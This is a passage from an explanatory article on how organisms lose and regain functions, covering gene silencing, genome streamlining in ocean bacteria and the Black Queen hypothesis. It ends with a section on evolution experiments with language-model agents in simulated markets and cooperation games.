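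All six lineages also had mutations in the gene for a protein closely related to H-NS, so they had probably adapted to the absence of H-NS in more than one way. But the deletions occurred only in lineages without H-NS. While H-NS silenced the genes, losing them brought little advantage, so *Salmonella* could carry them until it next encountered a host. In yeast, by contrast, the unused mating genes remain partly expressed.

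### Recovering citrate use

Silent genes can become useful again, and the best-known example occurred in one of Lenski's flasks. The medium contains about twelve times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose. According to *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, the recipe dates from 1950, when researchers added a large amount of citrate for a procedure that used penicillin. Later laboratories copied the recipe without needing so much citrate. *E. coli* could use citrate as food, and it has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that carries citrate into the cell. But this gene is normally off when oxygen is present, as it is in the flasks.

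Around generation 31,000, one of the twelve populations began to grow weakly on citrate. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* attributes this to a DNA rearrangement that let cells use the gene *citT* when oxygen was present. By generation 33,000, some cells had evolved a stronger version of this ability, and the population had grown several times larger. The population gained a new use for an old gene rather than regaining a lost function, since its ancestor could not eat citrate in these conditions either.

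The gene had to remain intact until then. If a gene breaks once in a million generations and its loss brings no advantage, it has a 97% chance of staying intact for 31,000 generations. In a mutator with a hundred times that mutation rate, the chance is about 5%.

When researchers restarted the population from frozen samples, they found that the ability to use citrate depended on earlier changes. The population had adapted to eating acetate, which altered its metabolism so that taking up citrate, previously harmful, became slightly beneficial. The weak form of citrate use also arose when strongly beneficial mutations had become rare, so other lineages were less likely to drive it out.

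Cells can recover the use of *citT* much faster if citrate is the only food. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* reports that another strain of *E. coli* produced citrate-eating mutants within 12 to 100 generations. In each case, the cells first made extra copies of *citT*, and one copy then joined a stretch of DNA that is active when oxygen is present. The same class of mutation took about 15 years to succeed in Lenski's flasks.

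This comparison is consistent with history being important in the original population. When citrate is the only food, even a little uptake keeps a cell alive. In a flask that also contains glucose, a mutant must outgrow neighbours that already grow well on glucose, and its new ability may disrupt a metabolism that evolved without it. A silent function can therefore stay intact but unused because the first step towards using it again gives no advantage.

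### Recovering flagella

The soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* swims by rotating long filaments called flagella. A protein called FleQ switches on the genes that build them. When researchers deleted the *fleQ* gene, the bacteria kept nearly all the genes for making flagella but could no longer make them.

On soft agar, bacteria that cannot move soon use up the food around them, so any mutant that can swim has a large advantage. *Evolutionary rewiring of bacterial regulatory networks* (Taylor, Mulley and colleagues, 2015) discusses populations that lacked FleQ, the protein that normally switches on the flagellar genes, and recovered their flagella by using a different protein, NtrC. NtrC normally switches on genes for absorbing nitrogen, but it is similar enough to FleQ to act on the flagellar genes too if it is active enough.

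*A mutational hotspot that determines highly repeatable evolution* explains the first step, a mutation elsewhere in the nitrogen system that leaves NtrC permanently overactive. The researchers used some strains that could not make viscosin, a substance that helps cells slide across a surface, to ensure that flagella were the only means of movement. The same mutation often appeared in separate populations, but small DNA changes that altered no proteins could create or remove this tendency.

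FleQ and NtrC belong to a family of 22 related proteins. In *Evolutionary innovation through transcription factor rewiring in microbes*, researchers removed both, and some populations still recovered their flagella by using a third member of the family. *Transcription factor expression levels and environmental signals constrain transcription factor innovation* reports that five more regulatory proteins could also fill this role when researchers made cells produce large amounts of them. Several proteins could therefore replace the missing switch, but which ones the bacteria could use depended on how active each protein already was.

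These experiments tested the loss of a switch soon after it happened, before the rest of the flagellar genes had time to decay. A population that had lived for hundreds of thousands of generations without swimming might have many broken parts, and then a new switch would not be enough.

### Switched off, damaged or deleted

Whether a function can return depends on what has happened to the genes behind it.

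If the genes are intact but switched off, a change in conditions may be enough to restore the function, as when yeast detects a mating partner. If the cell lacks a working switch for those conditions, it needs a mutation, as the citrate and flagella experiments showed. Such mutations can arise quickly in large populations if the function brings an immediate advantage.

A damaged gene's chance of recovery depends on how much of it is broken. Suppose a single wrong letter disables a gene, and only restoring the original letter repairs it. At *E. coli*'s normal mutation rate of about one mutation per thousand genomes copied, one of Lenski's flasks would produce such a repair roughly once a month. If two letters are wrong and neither repair helps by itself, a cell would need both at once, which would almost never happen. Weakened genes may also work again in milder conditions, as some did when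 Leiby and Marx grew the mutators at a lower temperature.

*The Extinction Dynamics of Bacterial Pseudogenes* compared several *Salmonella* genomes and found that newly broken genes were more likely to disappear than they would be if their removal were neutral. Few of the remaining broken genes had lost more than a fifth of their length. Broken genes are probably lost mainly through large deletions, which often remove neighbouring genes too.

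If the genes are gone, mutation cannot realistically rebuild them. The lineage would have to acquire them from another cell or evolve a substitute. The bacteria without *fleQ* could evolve a substitute because they had a related protein and still had the flagellar genes. Replacing *fleQ* would not restore flagella in a lineage that had also deleted those genes.

| Factor | Effect on loss | Best evidence |
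|---|---|---|
| Bottlenecks of one cell | Chance can spread large deletions, even harmful ones | Mutator lines of *Salmonella*, in Ochman |
| Large population and burdensome genes | Similar deletions spread within about 1,500 generations | *Methylobacterium*, in *Repeated, Selection-Driven Genome Reduction of Accessory Genes in Experimental Populations* |
| An idle system left running | Silencing it gives an advantage of up to about 2% per generation | Sterile yeast, in Lang and colleagues |
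| An idle system already switched off | Loss is slower and can be neutral | *Bacillus* spores, in Maughan and colleagues |
| Silencing removed | Cells soon delete the expensive genes | *Salmonella*, in *Silencing by H-NS Potentiated the Evolution of Salmonella* |
| Occasional use | Investment survives if each use repays the growth lost since the previous one | Two versions of a yeast gene, in Lang and colleagues |
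| Parts shared with a useful function | The unused function often survives | Avida programs |
| Genes intact but without a working switch | The function can return by mutation | Citrate use, in *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, and flagella, in Taylor and colleagues |
| Few spare genes left | Fitness recovers, but the deleted genes do not return | A minimal cell, in Moger-Reischer and colleagues |

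## Gene loss in wild bacteria and dependence on neighbours

The most numerous bacteria in the ocean have far fewer genes than most other bacteria, although they live in water where food is scarce. Biologists have no frozen ancestors of these species to grow in competition with the living bacteria, so they infer what the lineages lost, and why, mainly by comparing the genomes of living relatives.

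### Small genomes in the open ocean

*Pelagibacter ubique* belongs to SAR11, a group that accounts for about a quarter of all microbial cells in the ocean. *Genome Streamlining in a Cosmopolitan Oceanic Bacterium* (Giovannoni, Tripp and colleagues, 2005) reported that its genome has 1,308,759 DNA letters and 1,354 genes, the fewest then known in any free-living organism. *Vibrio* and several other marine bacteria that also feed on organic matter have genomes of 4.0 to 5.3 million letters.

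Almost none of *P. ubique*'s DNA is spare. The researchers found no broken genes, no leftover viral genes and no recently duplicated ones, and the median gap between neighbouring genes was three DNA letters. The cell has kept the genes for respiration, its cell wall and most of its building materials. It has almost none for swimming or for switching to a different way of life, and it lacks the genes for making five vitamins.

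*Prochlorococcus*, a photosynthetic bacterium that reaches similar numbers in the sea, also has a small genome of 1.66 to 2.41 million letters. Biologists explain both small genomes by genome streamlining, in which selection favours cells that use fewer resources to make DNA and its products. Nitrogen and phosphorus are often scarce in seawater, and every letter of DNA contains both. A cell that needs less of them to copy itself can divide sooner on the same supply. Streamlining also requires a very large population that avoids sharp crashes, because otherwise genetic drift would outweigh so small an advantage.

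The choice of letters also affects how much nitrogen DNA contains. A pair of the letters A and T has seven nitrogen atoms, and a pair of G and C has eight. Only 29.7% of *P. ubique*'s DNA is G and C, so it uses about 2.7% less nitrogen than DNA of the same length with equal amounts of all four letters. Having 1.3 million letters instead of 4 million saves much more, about two-thirds. According to *Implications of streamlining theory for microbial ecology* (Giovannoni, Thrash and Temperton, 2014), streamlined marine bacteria also tend to use less nitrogen in their proteins, with the amino acid lysine, which has two nitrogen atoms, in place of arginine, which has four.

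Unneeded DNA also takes a larger share of a small cell's energy budget. A *Pelagibacter* cell has a volume of about 0.01 cubic micrometres, a hundredth of that of the bacterium in the earlier energy estimates. If its energy budget is also a hundredth as large, deleting 1,000 letters gives an advantage of about 0.02%, compared with 0.0002% for the larger cell. If such deletions arose once in a million generations, half the population would have lost those letters after about 24,000 generations. *P. ubique* divides about once every two days, so this would take about 130 years.

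Small cell size may itself be an advantage, because a smaller cell has more surface for its volume, which helps it absorb scarce nutrients. About 67% of the protein in *Pelagibacter* from the Sargasso Sea is for transport. The genome fills about 30% of a *P. ubique* cell, so the cell could not shrink much further without losing DNA. This makes it difficult to tell whether selection favoured a small genome mainly for the nutrients it saves or for the smaller cell it allows.

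Faster copying probably isn't the reason. The 2014 review by Giovannoni and colleagues cites several studies that found no correlation between a bacterium's genome size and how quickly it divides. *P. ubique* itself grows slowly, and extra nutrients don't make it grow faster.

Streamlining leaves a cell less able to respond to change. Marine bacteria with large genomes can search for food, digest complex sugars and multiply quickly when nutrients arrive. They are often rare but occasionally bloom. *P. ubique* does better in the long periods between blooms, living on simple compounds that plankton release all the time.

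### Genomes that shrank by chance

Some bacteria that live inside other organisms have even smaller genomes, often with fewer than 1,000 genes, but biologists explain these differently. The standard example is *Buchnera*, a symbiont of aphids, meaning that it lives in close association with them.

The 2014 review describes how such a genome could shrink. Suppose a bacterium moves permanently into a host that makes certain amino acids. The bacterium switches off its own genes for making them, and selection no longer maintains those genes. Mutations gradually turn them into pseudogenes, broken genes that remain in the DNA. Bacteria delete DNA more often than they insert it, so the pseudogenes eventually disappear.

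Symbionts can lose useful genes too. Only a few cells may pass from one host to the next, so drift is strong, as it was in the laboratory lines of *Salmonella* that went through single-cell bottlenecks. Symbionts also have little contact with other bacteria, so they rarely regain a lost gene.

Losing one gene can lead to the loss of many more. The bacterium that causes leprosy has 1,116 pseudogenes, while its close relative that causes tuberculosis has six. The leprosy bacterium probably first lost several sigma factors through drift. These proteins direct the cell's machinery to particular sets of genes, so without them whole sets went unused and then decayed.

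Biologists distinguish the two routes by what they leave behind in the genome:

| | Streamlined free-living bacteria | Symbionts and parasites |
|---|---|---|
| Example | *Pelagibacter* | *Buchnera* |
| Main cause of shrinkage | Selection in very large populations | Drift in small ones, and relaxed selection |
| Core metabolism | Mostly intact | Partly lost |
| Pseudogenes | Rare | Frequent |
| DNA between genes | Very little | Varies widely |
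| Changes that alter proteins | Selection removes most of them | Accumulate faster |

The last row relies on the difference between DNA changes that alter the protein a gene codes for and those that don't, which biologists call synonymous. Selection removes most changes that damage useful proteins, so where selection is strong, related genomes differ mainly by synonymous changes. In symbionts, a larger share of the differences alter proteins, which suggests that drift let harmful changes spread.

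### Doubts about streamlining

The argument for streamlining depends on a large effective population size, but estimates of it are often small. Biologists usually base these estimates on the genetic diversity among living cells, because larger populations should hold more neutral variation. The estimates are typically low for the number of cells in the sea, which Giovannoni and colleagues call a stumbling block for the theory.

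The seriousness of the problem depends on how much DNA selection is supposed to have removed. With the 0.02% advantage above, selection could favour the loss of 1,000 letters wherever the effective population size exceeds about 4,000, so even a low estimate might be enough. Trimming ten letters from the gap between two genes would bring an advantage of only about two millionths, which selection could favour only in an effective population of more than about 430,000. The population estimates may also be misleading, because hitchhiking with helpful mutations can remove much of the genetic diversity that biologists use to calculate them.

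Mutation could also explain some of the pattern. Of the four *Prochlorococcus* genomes available in 2005, the two with the lowest share of G and C lacked a repair enzyme, and without it more G–C pairs turn into A–T pairs. Their nitrogen-poor DNA could therefore result from faulty repair. *P. ubique* has the enzyme, so its low share must have another cause. Small genomes are not always poor in G and C. *Genome-streamlined SAR202 bacteria are widely present and active in the euphotic ocean* cites two small genomes from the Caspian Sea that are more than 55% G and C.

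Nutrient shortage doesn't explain every small genome. Among bacteria that live in hot water, species that prefer higher temperatures have smaller genomes, and there is no sign that nitrogen or phosphorus is the cause. Sabath and colleagues, whose analysis the 2014 review discusses, thought that smaller cells might need less energy to maintain themselves at high temperatures. Bacteria from an aquifer in Colorado have genomes as short as 700,000 letters, although nitrogen was much more plentiful there than in the open sea. Giovannoni and colleagues suggest that nutrients may have been scarce at the site before people added them, but nobody can now check this.

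Some bacteria do well in nutrient-poor water without a small genome. *Gene Expansion and Positive Selection as Bacterial Adaptations to Oligotrophic Conditions* reports that the three prevalent types of bacteria had genomes of 3.5 to 4.0 million DNA letters, about average for bacteria. Genes took up about 92% of their DNA, slightly more than the typical 85% to 90%.

The 2014 review explains such cases by arguing that selection can shrink a genome only as far as the bacterium's way of life allows. A bacterium that moves between different environments needs more genes than one that floats in open water. This is plausible, but it could explain a genome of any size unless researchers have an independent measure of how complicated a bacterium's life is. The review uses the number of sigma factors, but that count comes from the same genomes whose size it is meant to explain, so it is not independent.

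Comparisons within a single family avoid some of these problems. *Evolution in action* compared members of the Methylophilaceae, a family of bacteria found in sediment and open water. The open-water strains, from lakes and the sea, had genomes of 1.26 to 1.36 million letters. One species with intermediate features had 1.75 million, and all the others had 2.37 to 3.25 million. Smaller genomes also had shorter gaps between genes, fewer duplicated genes and fewer genes for sensing the environment. Because these bacteria share much of their ancestry, habitat is a more convincing explanation for the differences than it would be among unrelated species.

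Genome shrinkage is not inevitable even in open water. *Ecogenomics and functional biogeography of the Roseobacter group in the global oceans* (2025) found signs of genome streamlining in all six clusters of open-water bacteria it examined. But within one cluster, species of the genus *Planktomarina* seem to have gained DNA again, perhaps because nutrients limited their growth less.

### The Black Queen hypothesis

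A cell can also lose a function it still needs if its neighbours perform it. In *The Black Queen Hypothesis*, Morris, Lenski and Zinser (2012) proposed a theory of how this happens, after noticing that no sequenced strain of *Prochlorococcus* has *katG*, the gene for catalase-peroxidase, an enzyme that breaks down hydrogen peroxide. Most strains of its close relative *Synechococcus* have the gene. Its absence is odd because sunlight produces hydrogen peroxide in seawater, and in filtered, sterile water a few hours of sunshine can produce enough to kill *Prochlorococcus*.

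*Prochlorococcus* survives in the sea because other microbes remove the peroxide. Peroxide passes through cell membranes about as easily as water does, so a cell that removes it from its own interior also lowers the amount outside. Such a function is called leaky because its benefit unavoidably reaches neighbours. Morris and colleagues call the cells that still perform a leaky function helpers, and those that depend on them beneficiaries.

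The Black Queen Hypothesis is named after the queen of spades in the card game Hearts. Players usually try to avoid this card because it carries as many penalty points as all the other cards together, but someone must hold it. The hypothesis is that some functions have a similar role in a community of microbes. The community needs them, but they use up the resources of the cells that perform them, and their benefits leak to neighbours. Each lineage does better without such a function, as long as enough others keep it.

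Losing the function brings a benefit, *B*, because the cell needs less of whatever limits its growth. If *Q_A* is the amount an ancestral cell needs and *Q_M* the amount a mutant without the function needs, then

*B* = (*Q_A* − *Q_M*) / *Q_A*

The loss also has a cost, *C*, which depends on how much help the neighbours provide. Let *k* be the total rate at which the function is available to a cell:

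*k* = *k*₀ + Σ *N_i* *L_i* *k_i*

Here *k*₀ is whatever the cell still does for itself. For each strain *i* in the community, *N_i* is how densely its cells live, *k_i* is how much of the function each cell performs, and *L_i* is the share that leaks out. Suppose that growth rises in a straight line with *k*, from *μ*₀ when *k* is zero to *μ_max* when *k* reaches *k_max*, the level that allows full growth. The cost is then the proportion of its growth rate that the mutant loses:

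*C* = (*k_max* − *k*)(*μ_max* − *μ*₀) / (*μ_max* *k_max*)

The mutant spreads if *B* is greater than *C*. If it can't grow at all without help, *μ*₀ is zero and *C* is the proportion of the required help that is missing. A mutant that saves 0.2% can then spread only if its neighbours supply more than 99.8% of what it needs for full growth, but one that saves 13% can spread if they supply more than 87%.

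The equations also show why the loss stops. As mutants replace helpers, fewer cells perform the function, so *k* falls and *C* rises. When *C* reaches *B*, losing the function no longer brings an advantage. If only the mutant and its ancestor are present, the two can coexist at that point, even if they compete for the same food. But if unrelated species provide enough help, the mutant can drive its ancestor to extinction, and the function survives only in those other species.

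In this model, the function survives because it becomes valuable to the individual cell again once it is scarce, and no cell gives up an advantage for the good of the community. In explanations based on kinship, by contrast, selection favours helping because the help goes to relatives. The model's reasoning doesn't depend on anything specific to bacteria, so it might also apply to duties that competing AI agents could leave to one another.

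### How fast the loss could spread

The enzyme that *katG* codes for contains iron, which is scarce in much of the ocean. Morris and colleagues estimate that *Prochlorococcus* needs about 0.2% less iron per cell than an ancestor with the enzyme would have needed, so *B* is 0.002. They assume that growth rises in the same proportion and that other organisms keep peroxide low. The ancestor doubles once a day, a growth rate of 0.69 per day, so the mutant's advantage is 0.002 × 0.69, or about 0.0014 per day.

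They also assume a population of about 10²⁵ cells, based on 10,000 cells per millilitre in the top ten metres of a quarter of the Earth's surface. For mutants to grow from a single cell to 99% of the population, their log-odds must rise from −57.6 to 4.6. At 0.0014 per day this takes about 45,000 days, or just under 125 years. After a century, only about one cell in a thousand would be a mutant.

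That estimate is cautious in one way, because so large a population would contain many mutants from the beginning. If mutations that stopped production of the enzyme arose once in a million divisions, mutants would make up 99% of cells after about 23 years. But the calculation also assumes that cells mix freely across a quarter of the Earth's surface and that every cell is short of iron. Patches of water with enough iron or too few helpers would slow the spread, as would the time currents take to carry cells around the globe.

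Even so, the calculation shows that a saving of 0.2% is large enough for selection to act on. It is harder to tell whether peroxide stayed low enough throughout. Because the saving is so small, the loss would have been an advantage only while neighbours removed almost all the harmful peroxide.

### Helpers that keep several functions

A lineage that has lost one function may lose the next more easily, because the same saving is a larger share of what the cell still needs. If a cell needs 100 units of iron, including ten for each of several leaky functions, losing one of these functions saves 10%. Losing a second saves ten of the remaining 90 units, or 11%, and losing a fifth saves 17%. A helper that has kept all of these functions would save only 10% by losing any one of them.

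Morris and colleagues suggest that communities could therefore divide into many specialised beneficiaries and a few helpers that keep a wide range of functions. They compare this with "shooting the moon" in Hearts, a risky way to win by collecting all the penalty cards. *The pan-genome as a shared genomic resource* adds that a helper has every function it needs after a bottleneck, unlike a beneficiary that has lost its neighbours.

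Nitrogen fixation, which turns nitrogen gas into a form that cells can use, may fit this pattern. It uses a lot of energy, and some of the product leaks out of the cell. Fewer than 1% of the ocean's cyanobacteria, the group that includes *Prochlorococcus*, can do it, although whole communities depend on it.

Beneficiaries harm helpers only where the two compete for the same limiting resource, so calling every beneficiary a cheat would be misleading. *Prochlorococcus* produces organic matter that its helpers eat, so if losing genes let it grow more, the helpers may have gained too. *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities* went further in 2024, arguing that the function need not reduce the helper's fitness. It only has to have reduced the fitness of the lineage that lost it.

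### Tests with living bacteria

Morris, Papoulis and Lenski (2014), in *Coexistence of evolving bacteria stabilized by a shared Black Queen function*, recreated the peroxide case in *E. coli*. They started with a strain that peroxide easily kills and gave it a plasmid (a small piece of DNA separate from the chromosome) carrying *katG*. Some daughter cells don't inherit the plasmid, so the populations kept producing cells without the gene.

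In medium without peroxide, cells without the plasmid outcompeted those that had it, because making the enzyme was a considerable burden. In medium with peroxide, the two types competed for the same food, but both were still present after at least 1,200 generations in all three replicate populations. Their proportions shifted whenever a helpful mutation arose in either type.

The cells without the plasmid never became independent of the helpers that kept it. The helpers came to remove peroxide faster than their ancestor, and their plasmid became less of a burden. A shared function can evidently improve in the lineage that keeps it. However, the plasmid made the function unusually burdensome and easy to lose, so the experiment is a better test of the reasoning behind the hypothesis than of what happened in the sea.

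Other researchers measured how much a cell gains when it stops making a nutrient that it can absorb instead. Biologists call a strain that can't make a nutrient it needs an auxotroph. *Less is more* (D'Souza, 2014) reports competitions between normal bacteria and 20 auxotrophic mutants of *E. coli* and *Acinetobacter baylyi*, each unable to make a particular amino acid, vitamin or component of DNA and RNA. When the missing nutrient was supplied, almost all the mutants had an advantage, typically around 13%, and its size depended on the nutrient's concentration.

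That is about 65 times the saving estimated for *katG*. If one cell in a million became an auxotroph each generation and auxotrophs had a 13% advantage, they would make up half the population in fewer than 200 generations.

Waschina's *Evolutionary systems biology of bacterial metabolic adaptation* found that the advantage of losing a gene depended strongly on which food the cells used for energy and carbon, because a nutrient that takes few resources to make from one food can take many to make from another. In more than half of the combinations tested, the effect of losing one gene also depended on which others the cell had already lost. Unlike in the iron example above, the savings therefore don't simply add up.

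D'Souza and Kost (2016), in *Experimental Evolution of Metabolic Dependency in Bacteria*, let auxotrophs evolve instead of engineering them, by repeatedly transferring populations of *E. coli* in media containing amino acids. Auxotrophs evolved in almost all populations in less than 2,000 generations, through mutations in the genes for making amino acids and in genes that regulate them. By the end, according to *Strengthen or Weaken*, the average strain isolated needed ten amino acids from its surroundings, and some strains needed all 20.

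In Lenski's flasks, cells had to make every amino acid themselves, and selection preserved the ability. Here, the experimenters added the amino acids, so the supply did not fall when cells stopped making them, and nothing prevented a strain from losing the ability to make all 20.

Auxotrophs also evolved in media without added amino acids, but much less often. They may have lived on amino acids that their neighbours leaked, as the Black Queen hypothesis predicts.

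### When neighbours don't leak enough

In 2026, *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities* reported how new *E. coli* auxotrophs grew among normal neighbours in microscopic channels, where researchers could watch individual cells. Without added amino acids, the auxotrophs grew poorly because their neighbours leaked so little. They did even worse in clusters, since each cluster used up the small amount available nearby. Auxotrophs had an advantage only when the researchers added amino acids or, in the accompanying mathematical model, when leakage exceeded a threshold.

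This agrees with the condition that *B* must exceed *C*, but it limits how often the process can begin. A 13% saving is useless to a mutant that gets only a small part of the amino acid it needs. The clusters also matter because a dividing cell leaves its descendants beside it. In a film or on a surface, a mutant's nearest neighbours therefore soon include its own descendants, which can't help it. Morris and colleagues assumed well-mixed water, where a rare mutant is surrounded almost entirely by helpers.

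*Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* notes that mutants that have lost genes will not necessarily coexist stably with helpers. For example, if a nutrient lingers in the water after most of its makers have gone, mutants could keep spreading for too long and then run short of it. *Labour sharing promotes coexistence in atrazine degrading bacterial communities* cites models in which mutual dependence is more likely when cells keep little of what they make.

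*Strengthen or Weaken* describes a simulation in which cells that could make three shared products lost these abilities at random. Every possible combination of losses appeared, producing seven new types. Three had lost one ability, three had lost two and one had lost all three. The simulation suggests that a uniform population can develop complex dependencies without any cell benefiting from the complexity itself.

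*The Constructive Black Queen hypothesis*, from 2024, describes models in which the same conditions also help new functions evolve. In neofunctionalisation, a spare copy of a gene acquires a new role. Selection for losing shared functions could make this more common in the models, even when carrying extra DNA reduced fitness. The effect disappeared when the shared product took few resources to make. The work shows that gene loss and innovation can occur together, but so far only in models.

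*Pelagibacter* doesn't fit the Black Queen hypothesis well. Most of what it has lost is regulation and the ability to respond to a wider range of conditions, and neighbours can't perform those functions for it. When it depends on outside nutrients, it can often use any of several alternatives. It can't use sulphate, the usual source of sulphur, but it can get sulphur from methionine, cysteine or either of two other compounds. Giovannoni and colleagues infer that selection favoured losses that didn't make it dependent on particular neighbours. The Black Queen hypothesis therefore explains some losses in streamlined bacteria, but others probably don't require help from neighbours.

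### What comparing genomes can establish

Morris and colleagues built a family tree of cyanobacteria from a gene that all cyanobacteria share and compared it with a tree of *katG*. The marine *Synechococcus* versions of *katG* formed a single branch. The simplest explanation is that the common ancestor of *Synechococcus* and *Prochlorococcus* had the gene and that several lineages later lost it. Bacteria often acquire *katG* from other species, yet no sequenced *Prochlorococcus* has it. Morris and colleagues take this as a sign that regaining it would bring no net benefit.

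Why the ancestor lost the gene is harder to establish, because its descendants would look the same today whether the loss saved iron, happened by chance or was a side effect of another change. The large population makes chance unlikely, but without the ancestor nobody can run a competition like the one that settled the ribose case. Present-day communities are an imperfect substitute. In 2025, *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress* reported that other photosynthetic plankton remove peroxide too, along with the bacteria that feed on organic matter, which biologists had regarded as the helpers. The researchers considered it impossible to say whether these plankton had contributed to the original loss.

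Even a list of missing functions can be wrong. In the 2005 analysis, *P. ubique* appeared to have pathways for all 20 amino acids, but later experiments with living cells showed that it needs glycine or a compound it can turn into glycine. A function can also look missing when it is present. OM43, a streamlined bacterium that feeds on methanol, lacks the usual genes for the first step in using it, but relies on a different enzyme that biologists had only recently recognised as able to carry out that step.

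The same caution applies to large surveys. D'Souza's analysis of 949 metabolic networks reconstructed from genomes suggested that auxotrophs are common among free-living bacteria as well as symbionts. Waschina estimates that more than 75% of species can't make at least one compound they need. Some of those species may make the compound with an enzyme that nobody has identified yet. The figure also doesn't distinguish losses caused by drift from those caused by selection, since either can remove the same gene.

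Repeated loss in separate lineages is stronger evidence against chance, as it was in Lenski's twelve populations. Of the 392 genomes in the SAR202 survey, 70 were small and low in G and C. If several branches shrank independently after moving into nutrient-poor water, while relatives elsewhere did not, chance would be a poor explanation. But lineages that move into open water also encounter different light, food, predators and neighbours, so comparing genomes can link the loss to the move without identifying which of these changes caused it.

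## Experiments on language-model agents

Most AI agents run on a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to continue a text. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, store what it has learned. To make an agent, a developer adds a system prompt (instructions the model reads before each task) and often tools, such as a web browser, and a memory of earlier work. Anyone who controls the agent can copy or change each of these parts, so an agent can pass on a trait in several ways.

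Researchers have only recently begun to test how such traits change over time. In some experiments, agents compete and new agents copy the successful ones. In others, a single agent repeatedly changes its own memory, files or weights without rivals. An ability can disappear in either case. As with bacteria, finding the cause of the loss requires comparing the agents with others that didn't go through the same process.

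### Twenty agents in a market

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with fixed weights, and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and submitted an answer.

The two-sentence ancestral prompt said only that the agent worked for an arithmetic service and should submit a number. To make the 20 founders, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote this prompt with variations, which served as mutations. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and writing was free. In the other, wrong answers were free, but the agent paid one unit for every token it wrote (a token is a short word or part of a longer one).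 An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. Its replacement received a mutated copy of a prompt from one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round.

Nobody told the agents about the payments or the threat of bankruptcy. They also received no feedback and kept no memory, so they couldn't economise or try harder to stay in business. Any adaptation had to come from differences among the prompts and from which agents went bankrupt.

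Selection was severe. The founders wrote about 310 tokens per answer, so in the token market a typical founder lost about 210 units per round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. In the accuracy market, an agent needed to get 80% of the problems right to break even, but the founders got only 37% right.

The researchers also ran a neutral condition with no payments or bankruptcies. Each round, they removed two agents at random and replaced each with a mutated copy of a randomly chosen agent. Prompts still varied and passed to new agents, but an agent's success did not affect whether it was removed or copied. They ran each condition ten times.

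| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The rise in accuracy in the neutral condition was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for 12 tests (p = 0.117; 0.039 before), but ten runs are too few to exclude a real rise. When a language model rewrites a prompt, it may tend to make the instructions more thorough, and thorough instructions produce better arithmetic. This would be a bias in the mutations themselves, which, unlike bacterial mutations, need not be biased towards damage.

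The neutral condition included any such bias, so the researchers could separate it from selection. Final accuracy was significantly lower in the token market than in the neutral condition, and significantly higher in the accuracy market. Token use in the accuracy market did not differ significantly from the neutral level, so selection may not have caused the rise in token use there.

The family trees also show the effect of selection. After 25 rounds, an average of 6.7 of the 20 founders still had descendants in the neutral condition, compared with 1.3 in the token market. In eight of the ten token-market runs, the whole population descended from a single founder.

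### Why accuracy collapsed

In the token market, an agent that answered correctly earned no more than one that guessed if both wrote the same number of tokens. Accuracy fell in this market but not in the neutral condition, which did not reward accuracy either, so the lack of reward alone does not explain the decline.

Accuracy collapsed because the model does long multiplication better when it writes out the steps, and in this market every written step cost money. Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents, and the correlation was almost as strong within each condition. Selection for short answers favoured prompts that suppressed the written steps, including one that called the agent "a silent calculator". This is antagonistic pleiotropy, since the same change to a prompt saved tokens and harmed the arithmetic.

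The agents' loss of accuracy resembles the silencing of a gene, which a single change can reverse, rather than the deletion of one. The agents still ran on the same model, and selection had changed only the heritable instructions that determined whether they used their ability. An agent given the ancestral prompt again should therefore do about as well as the founders, and one given a prompt from the accuracy market should do much better.

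The figures also suggest roughly how heavily a market would have to penalize errors for accuracy to survive. The accurate population wrote 283 more tokens per answer than the terse one and was right 84 percentage points more often. If a market charged for tokens and fined wrong answers, the accurate agents would do better once the fine exceeded the price of about 340 tokens (283/0.84). Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing such a mixed market next.

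Their experiment used one model, one kind of task and agents that never interacted. They chose some of the settings, including the population size and the mutation instruction, after a pilot run. The experiment therefore shows that a market can remove an ability it doesn't price, but not how often real markets would do so.

### Populations that copy successful strategies

Many of the values people hope AI agents will keep concern how the agents treat others, whereas an arithmetic answer affects nobody else in the market. Several researchers have tested whether cooperation survives when agents copy whichever agent earns the most.

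In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had language-model agents play a game of giving. Each agent started with 10 units. Every round the agents formed random pairs, and one member decided how much to give the other, who received twice that amount. Giving made the group richer but the giver poorer, unless others later gave in return. After each generation the better-performing half survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after receiving the survivors' advice.

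According to Pilgrim and colleagues, giving increased over ten generations among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those based on GPT-4o, and did not reliably increase among those based on Gemini 1.5. The experiment had no neutral condition, so the changes might reflect how each model tends to rewrite strategies. The agents also knew that their goal was to finish with as many units as possible and that the best half would survive. An agent that wanted only units could therefore have become generous because giving earned it more units.

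*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* reports that cooperation persisted for 100 generations among 50 agents based on GPT-4o, the model with which giving had declined. The agents were connected in a network and played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by cheating in any one round, but both do better if neither cheats. Their strategies were prompts that spread by copying and mutation. The stability of cooperation depended heavily on the shape of the network, so the underlying model alone doesn't determine whether cooperation lasts.

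Group size can matter even more. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each chose one of three language models and one of two attitudes, "Collective" or "Selfish". For each attitude, each model had written hundreds of strategies in words and then translated them into code. The users' agents played games in groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compared results with a random other user and might copy that user's choices.

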